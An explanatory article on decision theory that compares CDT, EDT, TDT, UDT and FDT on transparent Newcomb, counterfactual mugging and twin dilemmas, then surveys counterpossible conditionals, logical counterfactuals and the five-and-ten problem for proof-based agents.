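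Let *q* be her probability that she would take both boxes on seeing box B empty. If she sets the first node to "one box", the predictor fills box B with probability 0.99. Otherwise she sees an empty box and gets $1,000 with probability *q*. If she sets the node to "two boxes", the predictor fills box B only when she makes a mistake. The two expected values are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*
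- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*

(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint $10,010 as "$110,00".) An agent who finds box B empty should take both boxes, so *q* should be 1, which makes the totals $990,010 for taking one box when box B is full and $11,000 for taking both. The FDT agent takes one box even though she can see the million dollars.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the two problems "precisely equivalent", yet some philosophers would pay the driver and still take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the difference comes from the vivid image of dying in the desert or the feeling of betraying a rescuer, and conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. This weakens the intuition in favour of two-boxing, but it doesn't establish that one-boxing is right. A two-boxer could be consistent by refusing to pay the driver, or could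 pay out of gratitude, which the stated payoffs leave out.

The wording of the predictor's rule also matters. In some versions, the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take one box, and the rule doesn't specify what the agent sees. An agent could then follow the policy "take one box if and only if box B is empty" and make every prediction false, which contradicts the assumption that the predictor is reliable. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* recommends having predictions depend on the agent's decision rule, not on the agent's eventual decision. A prediction about what the agent would do on seeing a full box meets this condition.

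### Counterfactual mugging

TDT and UDT give different answers in counterfactual mugging, a problem that LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov posted in 2009. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $100 if it predicts she would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all this. The coin has landed heads, and she must decide whether to pay.

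A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45 under her prior, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. A UDT agent therefore pays the $10 even when she knows she will get nothing back. Dai modelled the case, with larger stakes, as a program with two branches. On heads, the program runs the agent's algorithm and subtracts her payment. On tails, it runs Omega's prediction of what the same algorithm outputs for "heads". Her output for "heads" affects the balance in both branches, provided that her mathematical intuition links the prediction to that output.

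A TDT agent also recognises that Omega's prediction depends on her decision computation. But because she has updated on heads, she assigns probability zero to the branch in which the prediction earns her money, so she sees paying as a pure loss. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an updating version of TDT handles problems well when the payoff depends only on what the agent does given the inputs she actually received, while UDT also handles problems in which the payoff depends on what she would have done given other inputs.

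CDT and EDT agents also refuse to pay Omega, although each would make a binding commitment to pay if offered one early enough. *Updateless Decision Theory* supposes that Omega predicts the agent's choice by scanning her and running a simulation. A CDT agent will commit only before the scan, because only then does her commitment cause the simulation to pay. An EDT agent will still commit after the scan if she hasn't seen the coin, because she treats her choice as evidence about the simulation's. Either agent might also pay after seeing heads if she thinks she could be the simulation, in which case her choice would earn the $100 for the original.

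### Arguments for ignoring the observation

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for one-boxing in the transparent problem, each of which also supports updateless choice more generally. One is that CDT and EDT agents with advance notice would bind themselves to take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if making this commitment is rational, so is acting predictably as though one had made it, which avoids the need for the resources and foresight that a real commitment requires.

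Some causal theorists endorse making the commitment but not performing the act, as they do in the original Newcomb's problem. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne used a related argument to defend standard decision theory in 2004. They argued that a decision rule is not defective if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), Meacham argues that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it.

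Demski and colleagues turn the point about commitment into a theorem. They assume that payoffs depend only on an agent's outward behaviour, not on how she arrives at it. Any policy that includes rewriting herself then has the same expected utility as another that produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting, so a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify herself. Proving the same for UDT 1.0 takes further assumptions, to exclude failures like the one in the coin example. Demski and colleagues find the result for UDT 1.1 unsatisfying, because one calculation fixes every response and the agent never has to trust a later decision that she cannot foresee. The theorem also doesn't show that a causal theorist is wrong to see nothing irrational in wanting to bind oneself.

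Another argument concerns the value of information. Economists usually hold that a fully rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, because she could always ignore it. In the transparent problem, however, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. If she couldn't see inside box B, she would take only that box, and a predictor who foresaw this would probably fill it. An FDT agent doesn't need the blindfold because she already acts as she would have committed to act. This is a stronger objection to EDT than to CDT, since a CDT agent takes both boxes even when blindfolded.

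Yudkowsky and Soares think both arguments are persuasive because of a third, that agents who take one box win more on average ($990,010, compared with $11,000 for agents who take both).

The main reply is that the agent already knows which branch she is in. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that most one-boxers leave with a million dollars and most two-boxers with $1,000. He still holds that taking both boxes is rational, because it guarantees anyone facing the choice $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that the kind of agent who follows this reasoning will find an empty box 99 times out of 100. That is true of the agent before the prediction, but Schwarz's point is about an agent who is looking at a full box. Critics have since strengthened the objection with a case called Bomb, in which the agent dies if she follows the best policy.

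Counterfactual mugging shows the disagreement more clearly than the transparent problem, where an agent who leaves the $1,000 behind still gets a million. An agent who pays Omega gets nothing, and the benefit goes to a version of her in a world she knows is not actual. When a reader objected that she has learned how the coin fell, cousin_it (2010) answered in *Another attempt to explain UDT* that a UDT agent cares about both worlds, with weights that never change, and that her decision has consequences in each. Demski and colleagues compare this to maximising total welfare across one's possible selves. The comparison explains why a UDT agent pays, but someone who cares only about the actual world will reject the weights, so the average of $45 gives her no reason to pay.

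Even in a case like this, an updateless agent may use evidence, depending on how Omega makes its prediction. Demski and colleagues vary the case by giving the coin an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and letting the agent watch several practice flips. In one version, Omega considers only what she would do after seeing those particular flips. The best policy is then to estimate the chance of heads, *h*, from the flips and pay if *h* × $10 is less than (1 − *h*) × $100, that is, if *h* is below 10/11. In the other version, Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to her overall chance of paying across all the practice flips she might have seen. The best policy is then to pay regardless of the flips, because the coin is fair on average. Whether she should also ignore the results of her own calculations is a harder question.

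### Separating the policy from the logic

UDT and FDT both differ from CDT in two ways. The agent evaluates a response without updating on her observation, and she counts effects on everything that depends logically on her procedure. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli separate these two changes using mechanised causal graphs. These graphs give each ordinary variable a second node, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its parents. The mechanism for the agent's act is her decision rule, which is her policy when the problem has a single decision.

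Updateless CDT lies between CDT and FDT. An updateless CDT agent intervenes on her decision rule instead of her act, and she doesn't condition on what she has seen. She maximises E(V | do(POLICY = π)) in an ordinary causal graph. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an arrow runs from her decision rule to the prediction, because the predictor examined her before filling the boxes. She therefore takes one box without any notion of logical dependence. Both changes are necessary, because if she chose a policy after updating on the full box, she would choose one that takes both boxes.

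When she plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with identical source code, the code compiles into the same policy on both machines, and both agents know this. The source code is a common cause of both policies, but intervening on her own policy doesn't change her twin's, so she defects. Policy selection alone does not produce cooperation here, because the players have nothing to observe and it makes no difference whether they update.

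An FDT agent maximises the same expression in a graph with logical arrows. For her, intervening on the policy means supposing that the code compiles differently everywhere, which changes her twin's policy too, so she cooperates. Combining the two choices gives six theories:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
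| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updating FDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless EDT gives the same answers as FDT in all three problems and requires only ordinary conditional probabilities. MacDermott and his co-authors think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers already regard as poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

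Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had earlier proposed a finer classification with three independent choices, which *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* summarises. An agent can evaluate her options by conditional probability or by causal counterfactuals. She can update on her observations or not. She can also regard herself as a particular physical object or as an algorithm, in which case she is choosing for every agent like her in a situation like hers. These choices yield eight theories, some of which have familiar names:

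| | Physical agent | Algorithmic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, updating | EDT | algorithmic EDT |
| Conditional, updateless | updateless EDT | UDT, as Dai intended it |
| Causal, updating | CDT | TDT, on its causal reading |
| Causal, updateless | updateless CDT | FDT |

MacDermott and his co-authors list six theories instead of eight because they doubt that the distinction between physical and algorithmic agents matters to someone who uses conditional probability. Evidence about what she will do here and now is also evidence about what agents like her do, and vice versa, so they think each of the two conditional rows describes a single theory. Dai's UDT may be an exception, because it seems to differ from updateless EDT on the smoking lesion problem. They prefer to group UDT with FDT, since both appear to rely on the same kind of dependence, but they acknowledge that the two are hard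 to compare while neither has a full formal definition.

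## Supposing that a function returned a different output

FDT and UDT agents compare the outputs that their procedure might return, although a fixed function can return only one of them on a given input. Suppose a program *f* plays Newcomb's problem by returning "one box" or "two boxes". The predictor runs a copy of *f* on another machine and puts $1,000,000 in box B if the copy returns "one box". In fact, *f* returns "one box". To show that this is the better output, we need to know what box B would contain if *f* returned "two boxes". But there is no possible world in which *f* returns "two boxes", just as there is none in which 6288 + 1048 equals 7337.

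FDT's supporters hold that the copy would also return "two boxes" and box B would be empty, but the predictor's rule, the $1,000 in box A and the rest of arithmetic would stay the same. A full theory of counterpossible conditionals would yield this answer from a description of the two machines, without a person having to supply it.

### Why the standard theory gives no answer

On the standard theory of counterfactuals, from Stalnaker and Lewis, "If A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in all the possible worlds that contain A and are otherwise most like ours. If no possible world contains A, the conditional is trivially true, whatever C is. Kocurek and Jerzak, in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, quote Lewis on such cases: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!" On this theory, if *f* returned "two boxes", box B would be empty and it would also be full,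 so the agent cannot calculate what two-boxing is worth.

Philosophers disagree about whether all counterpossibles (conditionals with impossible antecedents) are true, as the standard theory implies. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and so presumably could not have been fish. On the standard theory, it is true that whales would behave differently if they were fish, and also true that they would behave the same. Opponents reply that some counterpossibles are plainly false. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, use the example of Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. It seems true that people would have been surprised if he had succeeded, but false that sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. FDT requires that some counterpossibles be false,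 and it also requires a rule for telling them from the true ones.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz adds an argument from mathematical practice. To prove that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and accept everything that follows, including a contradiction. If an FDT agent supposes in this way that her function returns "two boxes", it follows that box B is empty, contains a million dollars and also contains a round square. The argument shows that this kind of supposing is useless to her. It doesn't rule out other kinds, since she wants to avoid the sort of contradiction that the mathematician is looking for.

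### "This very function" and "whatever algorithm I use"

Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that the problem arises less often than people assume. He is a causal decision theorist himself, but he grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument and writes the theory like this:

FDT(Δ, *a*) = Σ P(*s* ‖ argmax δ(Δ, *x*) = *a*) × V(*a*, *s*)

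- Δ is the decision situation, which consists of the agent's probabilities, options and utilities.
- δ is her decision algorithm. It gives each option *x* a score, and "argmax" picks the option with the highest score.
- *s* ranges over states of the world, and V(*a*, *s*) is the value of doing *a* in state *s*.
- P(*s* ‖ A) is the probability of *s* after "imaging" on A, a way of revising probabilities under a supposition. For simplicity, Kocurek reads it as the probability that *s* would be true if A were.

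To evaluate an act *a*, a CDT agent images on the proposition that she performs *a*, while an FDT agent images on the proposition that δ scores *a* highest. If δ is a fixed function, the FDT agent's proposition is impossible for every act except the one δ actually scores highest.

"My decision algorithm" can have two meanings. The number two could not have been odd, but the number of boxes on the table could have been, because there could have been three. Similarly, if the function *f* returns "one box", then "my algorithm returns 'two boxes'" is impossible when "my algorithm" names *f* itself, but possible when it means whatever algorithm I use, since I might have used another one. Schwarz asked why Yudkowsky and Soares don't use the second meaning and have the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is a contingent statement.

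On the contingent reading, the example needs no impossible worlds. We suppose that the first machine had held a different program, *g*, which returns "two boxes". The predictor would have copied *g*, the copy would have returned "two boxes", and box B would have been empty. FDT′, the variant that Yudkowsky and Soares rejected, failed because the agent imagined replacing her own function while the prediction was still based on the old one. Here the replacement happens early enough for the predictor to copy the new function. Kocurek thinks the contingent reading still gives FDT's answers in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus, a case in which Death has predicted which city the agent will be in.

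The twin prisoner's dilemma, which is not among his cases, is harder. If one twin had used a different algorithm, it doesn't follow that the other would have too, unless both machines loaded their program from one file and we suppose that the file was different. Two agents who came to reason alike independently, such as the humans and aliens who both discovered arithmetic, have no shared file that we could suppose was different.

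*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* proposes finding a function *f*′ that returns the other output and otherwise resembles *f*, then replacing *f* with *f*′ in every process that depends on *f*. The predictor's copy then runs *f*′ and box B is empty, without contradiction. The same substitution would apply to the twins. The proposal doesn't specify which resemblances matter, and it requires a list of the processes that depend on *f*, which FDT's graph lacks.

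The contingent reading is unavailable to an agent who is sure which function she runs and would stay sure whatever she supposed about its output. Kocurek calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness:

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmax δ̂(Δ, *x*) = *a*) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmax δ(Δ, *x*) = *a*) = 1

Here δ̂ means "whatever algorithm I use" and δ means "this very function". When an agent who satisfies the condition and runs *f* supposes that her algorithm returns "two boxes", she imagines *f* itself returning it, not some other program running in her place. Under modest further assumptions, the two readings coincide for her, so she has to reason about an impossibility.

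Kocurek points out that people rarely satisfy the condition, because they can't inspect their own decision-making. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who has learned her algorithm from years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or a decision theorist who is certain she would follow her favourite theory whatever it recommended. A program with access to its own source code might also satisfy the condition, and Soares and Fallenstein had such programs in mind. So his argument removes the problem for most people, but not for the agents FDT was originally meant for.

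### Three ways to model an impossibility

Some accounts add impossible worlds to the standard theory, and Kocurek and Jerzak describe the usual way of doing this. At possible worlds, "not", "and" and "or" work normally. At impossible worlds, the modeller decides separately whether each sentence is true, so "A and not A" can be true there. A counterpossible is true when its consequent is true at all the closest worlds, possible or not, where its antecedent is true.

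In one impossible world, *f* and its copy both return "two boxes" and box B is empty. In another, only *f* returns "two boxes", and box B is full. The construction allows either world to be closer to ours. We would pick the world with the empty box because we know the two machines run the same program, but a person has to build that knowledge into the measure of closeness.

Huang and Wen separate worlds that break the laws of logic from worlds that obey them but violate some other necessity. They argue that if gold had atomic number 50, it would still be a metal, and that we can reason about this case with ordinary logic even though having atomic number 79 is essential to gold. The distinction preserves useful inferences that we would lose if we let all of these worlds break the laws of logic.

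It isn't clear where the output of a program belongs in this scheme. The code of *f* and the axioms of arithmetic entail that *f* returns "one box". In a world that obeys logic and where *f* returns "two boxes", an axiom or a line of the code must therefore be different, and the modeller has to choose which. If the world breaks logic, the modeller again assigns truth values freely.

Huang and Wen also keep a common rule, the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, which makes every possible world closer than any impossible one. (In their logic, the rule covers logical possibility.) Kocurek notes that Counterfactual Robustness violates this rule. The agent runs a program that two-boxes in some possible world, and the rule makes that world closer than any impossible world in which *f* returns a different output. An impossible-worlds account for a self-inspecting FDT agent therefore has to give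 up one of the more natural constraints on closeness.

A second family, which includes FDT's own graph, extends causal models with nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise. Setting the node for *f* to "two boxes" empties box B, but only because the modeler drew arrows from *f* to the copy and from the copy to the box. Soares and Levinstein require any acceptable theory to keep copies of one function in "subjunctive lock-step", so that if one copy returned a different output on an input, all of them would. This requirement gives the right answer for copies of *f* but does not cover a predictor who uses a rough approximation of it.

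Kocurek and Jerzak give a third kind of account, in which a counterpossible shifts the meanings of words. For example, someone who defends Pluto's demotion might say that if Pluto were a planet, Ceres, Eris and many other objects would be planets too. The speaker keeps the solar system as it is and imagines a broader use of the word "planet". Kocurek and Jerzak treat "not", "and" and "or" in the same way, so an antecedent that sounds impossible becomes a coherent description in slightly different language.

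Formally, they evaluate a sentence at a pair made up of a world and a set of conventions for interpreting words. A counterfactual can change either or both. If we change only the conventions, so that "*f*" names a function that returns "two boxes", the machines still run the old program and box B stays full. To get an empty box, we also have to change the world. Some ordinary sentences change both, such as "If Pluto were a planet, astronomers would be overwhelmed by the number of planets to keep track of", since the actual astronomers are not overwhelmed.

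Many pairs fit the same supposition. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists five readings of "6288 + 1048 ≠ 7336". Addition could have an exception for those two numbers, the plus sign could stand for another operation such as subtraction, "1048" could name some other number, or the right-hand side could be in base 16. In the remaining reading, every symbol keeps its meaning, and subtracting 1048 from both sides gives 6288 ≠ 6288. Kocurek accepts that context decides which reinterpretations are reasonable and that the problem of counterpossibles "lingers" in this form. He suggests that artificial agents might learn which orderings or graphs earn them the most in typical situations. But such training could only compare the results of programs that really return different outputs, which is the contingent reading again.

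### Probabilities under an impossible supposition

Even a good account of counterpossibles would not be enough for FDT, because the agent also needs probabilities to calculate expected utility. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* doubts that her degrees of belief under the supposition would still obey the laws of probability. An agent who supposes that *f* returns "two boxes" presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, since she needs them to add up her payoffs. Those axioms entail that *f* returns "one box", so she is certain of the axioms and also certain that something they entail is false, which the laws of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility from conditions on rational preference, also covers FDT, but the theorem assumes that suppositions keep probabilities coherent.

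Kocurek illustrates the worry with the extreme case of supposing "A and not A". On that supposition, "A and not A" has probability 1. A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, so A and not-A each have probability 1. But the probabilities of A and not-A must sum to 1, so they can't both be 1.

Kocurek replies that "not" is used in two ways. The agent uses it in her own reasoning, where it may not behave classically when she supposes something impossible. The theorist uses it to state the laws of probability, where it always has its classical meaning. Kocurek writes the agent's version as ¬A and the theorist's as −A. At an impossible world, A and ¬A can both be true, but A and −A cannot, because A is either true there or it isn't. After imaging on "A and ¬A", that sentence therefore has probability 1 while "A and −A" has probability 0, so the laws of probability still hold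 when stated with −.

Spreading probability over impossible worlds answers the charge that the calculation for *f* is incoherent, because the weights can add up to 1 and the agent can take a weighted average of the payoffs. But it doesn't tell her which impossible worlds should get the weight. To suppose that *f* returns "two boxes", she has to keep the inference from "the copy returns 'two boxes'" to "box B is empty", and drop the inference from the code of *f* to "*f* returns 'one box'". Both inferences are sound, and she can distinguish them only by her purpose in making the supposition.

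Schwarz also asks whether the agent may hold her other outputs fixed. Suppose *f* also plays the twin prisoner's dilemma and returns "cooperate". If *f* returned "two boxes" in Newcomb's problem, would it still cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma? If not, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another. FDT's graph has a separate node for each input, so setting one node doesn't change the others unless an arrow connects them. But both outputs may depend on the same lines of code, in which case it is unclear why changing one wouldn't change the other.

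### Cutting links and forgetting facts

*Operationalizing FDT*, a post from 2026, takes a graph of logical causes as given and considers what it means to intervene on it. In an ordinary causal graph, an agent who sets her act cuts the arrows leading into it. She doesn't need to decide what to do about observations downstream of the act, because she hasn't made them yet. In a logical graph, she may already have made some of them. For example, the rescued hitchhiker can see that she is in town, and her being in town is downstream of whether her algorithm pays.

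The post therefore separates the choice of whether to cut the links into the agent's output from the choice of whether to forget what she has observed downstream of it. In its version of Parfit's hitchhiker, rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. If she keeps the observation that she is in town, paying is worth 999 and refusing is worth 1,000. If she forgets it, paying is still worth 999, but refusing is worth 0 because the driver would have left her in the desert.

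| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut links into the output** | refuses to pay | pays |
| **Leave links into the output** | refuses to pay (this is EDT) | pays |

So forgetting alone produces the result in this case. FDT's equation has the same effect because the agent never conditions on what she sees. For *f*, we would forget that box B is full before setting the output to "two boxes".

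The choice about incoming links matters in a different sort of problem. Soares and Levinstein describe an honest blackmailer who can predict a homeowner's response. He writes to her only if either her house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or it has termites, which will cost her $1,000,000, and she won't pay. Paying would be evidence that the house has no termites, but it would not get rid of any.

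In the logical version, the agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both, although burning money is not upstream of her death. If she forgets downstream facts but leaves the incoming links, she burns the $10, because doing so is evidence that she will live. If she also cuts the links, she keeps her money. The post doesn't settle which is right. It also questions whether an agent who never updates on observations could learn such a fact without a real logical connection between the two events.

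*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* uses a similar kind of forgetting instead of an intervention. In the transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, an agent who sees the million knows she will take one box, so she has no consistent alternative to compare it with. The post proposes erasing information until more than one consistent case remains. If we erase her decision, and with it the sight of the million, she can either take one box and get $1,000,000 or take both and get $1,000.

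We have to choose carefully how much to erase. Suppose she later chooses between $1,000 and $2,000 if she took one box, or between nothing and $10 million if she took both. If we erase everything about how she decides, some one-boxers end up with more money than others, so "what one-boxers get" has no single value. The post's remedy is to compare whole policies that cover all three choices. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million. In the simpler case of *f*, we would erase its output and the contents of box B but keep the fact that the predictor runs a copy. The answer depends on that fact, but no rule in the method requires us to keep it.

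### Where logical arrows might come from

*Operationalizing FDT* also offers three ways to define the graph, all of which treat logical causation as a pattern of dependence among logical facts. The first uses the agent's probabilities. If she hasn't worked out what *f* returns, she can assign joint probabilities to "*f* returns 'one box'" and "box B is full" and check which facts become independent given other facts. Statisticians use such patterns to narrow down causal graphs.

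With only these two facts, the method finds a connection between *f* and the prediction but not its direction, because an arrow either way fits her probabilities. If she used the graph with the arrow from the prediction to *f* and cut the links into her output, she would take both boxes. A third variable can settle the direction. Suppose the copying process sometimes introduces an error, and errors are independent of what *f* returns. Once she learns the prediction, errors and *f*'s output become dependent. For example, if the predictor said "two boxes" and *f* returned "one box", there must have been an error. That pattern fits only a graph in which both arrows point towards the prediction. The post argues more generally that real graphs are rich enough for some dependence to settle the direction. An idealised perfect predictor makes no errors, so it doesn't provide this evidence.

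The method also fails once the agent knows the output of *f*, because something she is certain of can't be correlated with anything else. To use the method, she would need to return to a state in which she didn't know the output but still knew how it was related to the copy.

The second proposal is to take that state from an earlier stage of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns gradually improving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. For a program as short as *f*, a suitable stage may not exist. The inductor might compute the output of *f* before its probabilities reflect that the second machine runs the same code. At every stage, its probabilities would then either leave out the connection or already settle both outputs. Even if a suitable stage existed, somebody would have to choose it.

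The third proposal uses algorithmic mutual information, which measures how much describing one string helps with describing another. For strings X and Y, it is K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y), where K is the length of the shortest program that produces a string, or both strings together. The post applies the idea to proofs, so that two facts are connected when their shortest proofs share structure. It then extends this to heuristic arguments, which can make a claim very likely without proving it. The shortest argument that *f* returns "one box" and the shortest argument that box B is full both follow the same code, so the two facts count as connected even for someone who already knows both.

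One reader objected that this detects only positive dependence, since a proof of one fact can never make another harder to prove. Another problem is that shared structure shows that two true facts are connected, but an FDT agent needs to know what would be in the box if one of them were false. Two programs that happen to call the same sorting routine would also share structure, even though neither program's output depends on the other's.

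In the post's working procedure, the agent guesses the graph intuitively, checks the guess against the conditional dependencies, and revises it until they agree. The post acknowledges that a proper formalisation, which is still to be developed, would not need the guess.

### Counting the same copies twice

Treating one decision as the decision of many copies also causes problems with beliefs about which copy one is. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters toss a fair coin. On heads they wake the agent once, and on tails they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she gives more weight to possibilities that contain more wakings like hers, so on waking she puts the probability of tails at two thirds.

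Suppose that at each waking she may take a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. Before the experiment, a plan to accept has an expected value of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $3, a loss of 50 cents. On waking, an EDT agent who uses SIA treats her choice as settling both tails bets and calculates 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, a gain of about 33 cents. She accepts, and would do so as long as the loss on heads was under $4. She has counted the second waking twice, once in her probabilities and once in the consequences of her choice. FDT agents also treat what every copy does as a consequence of the decision, so by default they make the same mistake.

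*Operationalizing FDT* offers no elegant solution and borrows a fix from EDT. The agent never updates on observations, which keeps her probability of tails at one half and leads her to reject the bet. But she still has to learn from logical arguments, or she could not calculate anything. She must therefore treat working out a sum in her head differently from reading the answer off a calculator, a distinction the post calls "arbitrary and ugly". A reader asked why giving up updates should count as a drawback if it removes the problem.

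CDT avoids the double counting. On waking, a CDT agent treats her choice as determining only one bet, calculates 2/3 × $1 − 1/3 × $3, and declines. But the post argues that CDT also depends on impossible suppositions. In one example, someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. She gets $1,000 if at least two copies press a button, but loses $1 if exactly one does. A CDT agent who expects the other copies not to press won't press either, because she thinks she would lose $1. Yet identical deterministic copies must all make the same choice, so it is logically impossible for exactly one to press. The example weakens the objection that only FDT needs impossible suppositions, though it doesn't make FDT's suppositions any clearer.

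### Discarding contradictory worlds

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* tries to turn Schwarz's objection into a method. If *f* returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "two boxes" lets us prove anything, including 0 = 1, while supposing that it returns "one box" does not. We could therefore discard every supposition that leads to 0 = 1, and the one left would give the function's actual output. The post admits that the idea "probably won't work". FDT has no set of axioms to search from, and failing to find a contradiction doesn't prove that there is none.

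A more basic fault is that the method identifies the output a function has, while an agent who is still choosing needs to know which output would be better. If *f* in the example had been a bad program that returned "two boxes", the method would have discarded "one box" and kept "two boxes". To choose, the agent has to assign a value to the alternative she will reject, but the method discards it before she can. An agent that searches for proofs about its own outputs runs into the same explosion of consequences, where it finds valid but spurious proofs that the act it doesn't take would have turned out badly.

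## Deriving consequences by proof search

If an agent and its world are both computer programs, the utility of each act follows from their code, and the agent can try to prove what it is. Proof-based UDT chooses by searching for such proofs, which replace Dai's unspecified "mathematical intuition". This makes the theory precise enough for researchers to work out exactly what such an agent does, including that in some very simple cases it takes $5 when it could have had $10.

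### The agent and the world as programs

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, describes one version in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The world is a program U() that returns the agent's payoff. It runs the agent's program, A(), which returns an act. A() has access to the code of both programs and reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can describe programs and proofs because a number can encode each of them. For each act *a*, the agent looks for a payoff *u* such that PA proves:

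A() = *a* → U() = *u*

It then returns the act with the highest payoff it has found. The arrow means "if … then" as in elementary logic, so the whole statement is true whenever its first half is false.

Such a search might never end, so Slepnev gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether PA proves a given sentence. The result defines the best act but can't be run as a program.

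In Newcomb's problem, the world program U() calls the agent A() twice. The first call is the prediction, and U() puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the answer is "one box". The second call is the agent's actual choice, and U() adds up the contents of the boxes the agent takes. Both calls must return the same answer, so PA proves from the code of U() alone that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. An agent that acts on these two proofs takes one box.

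Soares and Fallenstein apply a similar algorithm to their version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which exploiting the twin would yield 3 and mutual cooperation yields 2. Their agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst, searches for a PA proof that some act would lead to each one, and returns the first act for which it finds a proof. It finds no proof that either act leads to 3. Because the twin runs the same program, the agent then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates.

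FDT needs someone to draw a graph showing where the agent's procedure appears in the world. A proof-based agent doesn't need this graph, because its proofs cover its copies wherever they are. If someone scrambles the world program, Slepnev's agent still one-boxes as long as PA can prove that the scrambled program is equivalent to the original.

### Löb's theorem

The trouble with this method comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns what PA can prove about its own proofs:

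If PA proves "if PA proves P, then P", then PA proves P.

Logicians write □P for "PA proves P", so by the theorem, whenever PA proves □P → P, it also proves P. PA therefore proves □P → P only for sentences that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because everything PA proves is true, which makes □P → P true for every sentence P. For example, if P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to "PA is consistent". PA therefore can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

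The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If PA proves S, then P." Assume that PA proves □P → P.

1. Suppose PA proves S. PA can check its own proofs, so it also proves "PA proves S".
2. Together, S and "PA proves S" imply P, so PA proves P.
3. By the assumption, P is then true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if PA proves S, then P. But that is what S states, and PA can carry out this argument itself, so PA proves S.
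5. By steps 1 and 2, PA proves P.

Löb's theorem also lets programs that read each other's code cooperate, but it can make a bad choice self-fulfilling for an agent that acts on proofs about itself.

### The five-and-ten problem

If an agent doesn't take an act, the statement "if it takes this act, it gets nothing" is true simply because its first half is false. The Alignment Forum entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* uses that term for low evaluations of an act that can be proved only because they are self-fulfilling.

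In the standard example, the agent chooses between $5 and $10, and the world program pays the amount it takes. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how a proof-based agent can end up with $5. For each act, the agent asks the oracle about one possible payoff at a time and records the first payoff that PA can prove for that act. Suppose it first asks about a payoff of 5 for taking $5, and about a payoff of 0 for taking $10. Let P be the sentence "The agent takes $5."

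1. PA proves "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5" from the world's code, so the agent records 5 for that act.
2. Suppose PA proves P.
3. The agent can take only one amount, so PA also proves that it does not take $10.
4. PA therefore proves "if the agent takes $10, it gets $0", because the first half is false.
5. This is the first sentence the agent asks about for that act, so it records 0 for taking $10.
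6. It compares 5 with 0 and takes $5, so P is true.
7. PA can carry out steps 1 to 6, so it proves □P → P.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
9. Everything PA proves is true, so the agent takes $5.

Every step is valid. PA also proves "if the agent takes $10, it gets $10", but the agent never looks for that proof because it has already recorded 0. Both sentences are true, since the agent doesn't take the $10. If it took the $10, PA would have proved a false sentence.

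Steps 1 and 5 depend on the order of the search. PA has to prove both that a proof exists and that the agent will act on it. Benson-Tilsen notes that these steps can't always be justified, because the same argument would then prove that the agent takes $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

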